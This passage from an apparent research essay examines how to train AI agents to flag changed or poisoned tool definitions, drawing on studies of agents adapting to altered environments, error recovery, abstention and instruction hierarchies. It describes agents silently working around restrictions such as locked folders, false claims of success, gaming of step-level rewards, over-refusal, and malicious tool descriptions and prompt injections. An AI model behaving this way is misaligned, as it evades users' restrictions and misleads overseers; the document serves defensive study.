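stopped to ask: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

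Training reinforces the silent attempts and the ones with a mention equally, and pushes hard against asking.

Something similar happens with unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They instructed the models in every prompt to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, but training still cut the rate at which models did so, in some cases by 80% or more. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems. When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, it declined 85%. It also declined more unanswerable factual questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to decline. *AbstentionBench*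 (2025) also found that a training stage with automatically checked rewards made a model worse at abstaining.

Training on successful runs can have a similar effect on agents. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld's everyday jobs and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. The first completed more AppWorld tasks (44.2% against 34.5%). Both rarely used the unexpected solution left for them to find, but the first used it less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

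### AGNI and training on altered environments

The most relevant training experiment so far comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. Their system, AGNI, takes a command-line task that an agent can complete and changes something that the agent relied on:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times. AGNI continues only if at least one attempt succeeds.
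2. The model studies the attempts and lists assumptions that the task never stated, such as that a folder is writable.
3. It alters the environment so that one assumption fails, and writes a solution for the altered version. The user's instruction and the scoring program stay the same.
4. AGNI checks that the old solution now fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task. AGNI keeps the task only if some attempt succeeds, every successful attempt adapted to the change, and none cheated.

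In one task, the agent has to recover a lost edit to a biography with Git. In the altered version, Git keeps the outdated text and marks the conflict as resolved, though it displays a notice that it has reused an old decision. Kimi-2.6 saw that the requested edit was missing and restored it in one run, but in another it accepted Git's status and saved the old biography.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 140 pairs of original and altered tasks:

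| Model | Original tasks completed | Altered tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

On two other sets of tasks, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. These drops overstate the effect of ordinary changes, because AGNI discards any change that leaves the old solution working. The changes were also in place before the agent started, so its expectations came from training and nothing it used changed during the run.

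When the instruction stated what had changed, without suggesting a remedy, models recovered on average 71.7% of the lost success, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% for individual models. This is good evidence that a notice from the client would help an agent adapt, although a notice halfway through a task leaves less room to plan than one at the start.

The agents often noticed that something was wrong without being told. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the problem in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose it in 78.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

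Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and tested it on the same 140 pairs, none of which it had trained on:

| Training with GRPO | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |
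| The same pairs, with labelled steps | 64.3% | 37.9% |

For the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training on ordinary tasks barely helped with altered ones, but replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones more than doubled the success rate. With paired tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5%. Gains were small on tasks from a different source, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 2.7% to 5.0%.

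A model trained with a different method, ECHO, reached 26.3% on altered tasks without having trained on any. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. Predicting its tools' output might help a model notice when the output is odd, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Rewarding the labelled steps worked less well. One reward gave credit for new fixes after the agent had labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. The agent then diagnosed or revised soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But its share of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The best of three such rewards reached a success rate of 38.8%, hardly above the 37.9% without one. A reward for flagging could go wrong in the same way if it credits anything that looks like a flag.

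AGNI rewards an agent for adapting to a change but never for telling the user about it. The score depends on the final state of the environment, and the command the trained agent uses to signal that it has finished carries no message. Some adaptations would be unwelcome on a real computer. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only, where an agent can succeed by restoring write access. On a real computer, somebody may have locked that folder on purpose. Such training could therefore make a model more likely to work around restrictions, a habit Anthropic found in its own models.

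### Recovery from errors

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) taught models by example instead. The researchers took records of agents using tools, inserted failures such as time-outs and rejected logins, and had GPT-5 write the steps that should follow. They fine-tuned several models on more than 50,000 of these records. When a trained agent meets an error, software also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and supplies its remedy.

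Recovery from tool failures rose from 23.75% to 89.86% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 (the main table has 89.68%). Without the lookup, which runs in separate software beside the model, recovery was 61.4%, so about 43% of the improvement depended on it. GPT-5 wrote the lessons, simulated the tools and graded the results, which may have favoured agents that had learned from it.

The remedies include both flagging and silent adaptation. For a rejected login or a missing permission, the agent should stop and report the failure. For a malformed request, it should reread the documentation, correct the arguments and try again. If a server renamed `recipient`, the second remedy would teach the agent to continue without reporting the change. For Gemma, false claims of success also fell from 71% to about 17% of failures. This drop matters because, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure*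 (2026) points out, a model that recognises its own uncertainty does not necessarily disclose it. A developer who wants disclosure has to train for it directly.

### Training models to ask and to report

Training can teach a model when to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a model questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous because they left out a detail such as the year. Prompting failed, much as telling agents to check every result had failed for Kraishan. Depending on the prompt, the model never asked, always asked, or asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations produced a model that never asked. The researchers then added a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking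 about a clear one. The trained model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones.

About 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so roughly 39% of the model's requests for clarification were justified. If only one tool change in 1,000 warranted a question and the rates stayed the same, about one question in 300 would be justified. The method clearly teaches a model to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, but an agent that flags tool changes would need a far lower rate of false alarms.

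Training can also reward a model for the content of its questions and reports. Li and colleagues gave more credit for a question if the user's reply made the right answer more probable, as measured by a copy of the model that was not being trained. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining an unanswerable question and for correctly identifying what was missing. Training could reward flags in the same way, so that "Something about `send_notice` has changed" would earn less than "`send_notice` now asks for bank details, which this task doesn't need".

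Another approach is to score the report separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. In a quarter of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 first performed a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests Confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* explains that an honest report earns a reward even if the main answer was deceptive. For changed tools, a separate score would remove the conflict in the GRPO example, because an agent would keep its reward for finishing even if it admitted what it had adapted to. But a report at the end comes too late to stop a notice from going out, so the agent would also need to be rewarded for reporting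 before it acts.

Models can also learn to distrust instructions from tools. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to resolve conflicts between instructions by following the system's first, then the developer's, then the user's, and those in tool results last. During training, a second model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them to target GPT-5-Mini's current weaknesses. Resistance to instructions hidden in tool output rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test and from 88% to 91% on a public one.

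This training may not protect against a changed tool definition. Guo and colleagues treat only the results of tool calls as untrusted and put tool definitions in the system message. A request for bank details in a tool's description would therefore have the same authority as the rest of that message, unless the developer marked it as third-party text.

### What a training set would need

A training set for flagging could borrow AGNI's pairing of tasks, but with the change in the middle of the episode and a score for what the agent tells the user. Some episodes for the supplier agent might look like this:

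| Task | What happens after the 17th notice | Should the agent flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify suppliers of balances | The client reloads the same definition | No |
| Notify suppliers of balances | The publisher rewords the description | No |
| Notify suppliers of balances | The description requests bank details | Yes, before the next notice |
| Ask suppliers to confirm the bank details on file | The description requests bank details | No |
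| Notify suppliers of balances, in short texts | `text` may contain at most 500 characters | No |
| Notify suppliers of balances, in long texts | `text` may contain at most 500 characters | Yes, before the first long notice |

The same edit to a tool needs a flag in one task and not in another, so a model can't score well by flagging every edit that mentions bank details. Episodes in which no tool changes discourage the model from raising a flag whenever the client reloads the tool list. The model's context has to include both the old and new definitions of the tool, or the reward would train it to guess at differences it can't see.

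The environment should include a simulated user who answers the agent's flags and lets it continue. The agent could flag a change with a structured call that names the tool, the altered part of its definition and the remaining calls affected. A program could then check the flag against the change the researchers made. Guo and colleagues also preferred simple programs to a language model judge, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

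Harmless changes, such as the 1,197 altered schemas that Ameur and colleagues examined, are easy to collect from publishers' release histories. Researchers would have to write most of the harmful ones. They should reserve some kinds of change entirely for testing, such as new default values or altered read-only hints. Otherwise a high score could mean that the model had memorised the kinds it trained on.

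### How much to pay for a flag

Suppose a correct flag earns *b*, a false one costs *a*, and silence earns nothing. If the model's evidence gives a probability *p* that the change deserves a flag, flagging is worth

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*

This is positive when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the threshold is 0.2. The average reward for a flag is 0.5 at *p* = 0.3 and −0.5 at *p* = 0.1. If missing a change carries a penalty of *m*, the threshold drops to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *m*). Li and colleagues set all three to 0.3, so asking is worthwhile when the probability is above one third, ignoring any effect that asking has on the answer. In a related experiment on mathematics and factual questions, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy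 and wrong answers.

The reward for finishing can undo this. If completing the task earns *R* and a flag ends the episode, the agent gives up *R* by flagging, and the condition becomes

*p* > (*a* + *R*) / (*a* + *b*)

The threshold doubles to 0.4 when *R* = 1 and rises to 1 when *R* = 4, at which point flagging would not be worthwhile even if the agent were certain the tool had changed. The simulated user therefore has to let the agent resume.

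A less obvious problem is that the model will flag too often in real use if harmful changes are much more common in training. For example, half of the training episodes might need a flag when only one in 1,000 real changes does. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the model learns to flag once the probability that a change is harmful reaches 0.2. In training, the probability is that high even when the evidence is four times as likely for a harmless change as for a harmful one. In real use, the same evidence would mean a probability of about one in 4,000, and reaching 0.2 would take evidence about 250 times as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one. The developer could make harmful changes much rarer in training, which is slow, or keep the even split and set *a* at about 250 times *b*.

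The values should also reflect the stakes. In the earlier invented example, a question cost $2 and had a 50% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss. A justified question was then worth $4,998 on average and a needless one cost $2, so the threshold would be 0.0004. A threshold of 0.2 suits milder harms, or users who already get more questions than they read. A developer could use a low threshold for adding a line to the final report and a higher one for asking a question that halts the work.

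### Objections to training

The model is most likely to fail by flagging too often. When Guo and colleagues left out the training cases that penalise needless refusals, their model's score for avoiding such refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Harmless changes in the training set serve the same purpose as those cases, and the results suggest that they work. They would still have to reduce false alarms well below the 26.0% that Li and colleagues reported.

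If language models write all the harmful descriptions used in training, those descriptions may share a tone that real attackers' text lacks, and a model might learn to flag that tone instead of the harm. Models trained to resist hidden instructions have had a similar problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains that phrases such as "ignore instructions" are much more common in the attack examples than in the harmless ones, and that the attacks tend to come at the end of the prompt. The model learns to rely on the phrase and the position, so it misses disguised attacks and refuses harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, and models rejected up to 90% of harmless tasks placed at the end of a prompt, compared with fewer than 10% before the training.

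Giving the same edit opposite labels in different tasks removes some of these shortcuts. Using real release histories, varying the timing of changes and having several authors write the harmful ones would remove others. Some shortcuts may still remain, so the model should also be tested on kinds of change it has never seen.

Attackers can also adapt. Guo and colleagues paid people to break their trained model and let them refine each attack. The attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training, and on 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. Only 0.4% of single attempts against the trained model worked, so the attackers needed many attempts. But an attacker planning a rug pull can privately try hundreds of descriptions against any publicly available model and publish only the one that works. Training against an attacker that keeps improving makes attacks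 harder but doesn't rule them out.

Finally, training a model to flag changes doesn't guarantee that it will. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* reports that malicious tool descriptions succeeded in 1.5% of tests with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. No vendor promises a particular level of resistance, and any model update could change it, so a user might suddenly stop getting flags without changing their own software. This is a decisive argument against relying on training alone, but training may still be worthwhile if the client compares tool definitions and enforces holds whether or not the model flags a change. The developer would also need to repeat the flagging tests with every new model.

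Some developers may prefer to train a separate model to watch the agent. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector to find the faulty step in a run so that the agent can go back and try again. It notes that existing data seldom contain labelled examples of things going wrong. A model that flags tool changes would need such examples too. Going back doesn't help once a supplier has read the notice, so the detector would have to run before each permanent action.

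### Training compared with a notice

Since disclosure alone recovered most of the lost success in AGNI's tests, a notice from the client might make special training unnecessary. Singh and colleagues disclosed changes to seven existing models and trained two smaller ones, so their results don't show how much training adds once the agent knows about the change. An experiment could compare four arrangements:

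| | Client replaces the definition silently | Client announces the change and shows both definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the extra training | What most agents have now | The effect of a notice alone |
| Model trained to flag | The effect of training alone | Both together |

Another model should receive the same amount of training on the same tasks, but with a reward only for completing them. This separates the effect of the flagging reward from the effect of extra practice. If the argument about silent adaptation is right, this model should complete more tasks than the original model and report fewer changes to the user.

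All the models would face the same held-out episodes. The researchers would separately record whether the agent flagged a change that mattered, whether it did so before its next permanent action, how often it flagged harmless changes, and whether its remaining notices were right. To distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%, they would need about 150 harmful episodes for each arrangement, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample because harmless changes are much more common in practice. With 1,000 harmless episodes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

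The program that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use to check calls and request repairs would also be worth adding, and it needs no retraining. In their main tests with harmless changes, a program could detect 65 of the 67 calls that went wrong after a definition changed. Training is more useful when the call is valid but the user would still object, as with a notice that includes bank details.

If the untrained model flags changes nearly as well as the trained one when it receives a notice, developers should spend their effort on clients. The case for training would be strongest if both models caught the harmful changes but the trained one raised far fewer false alarms, because a model that receives a notice must still judge whether the user needs to know about the change.
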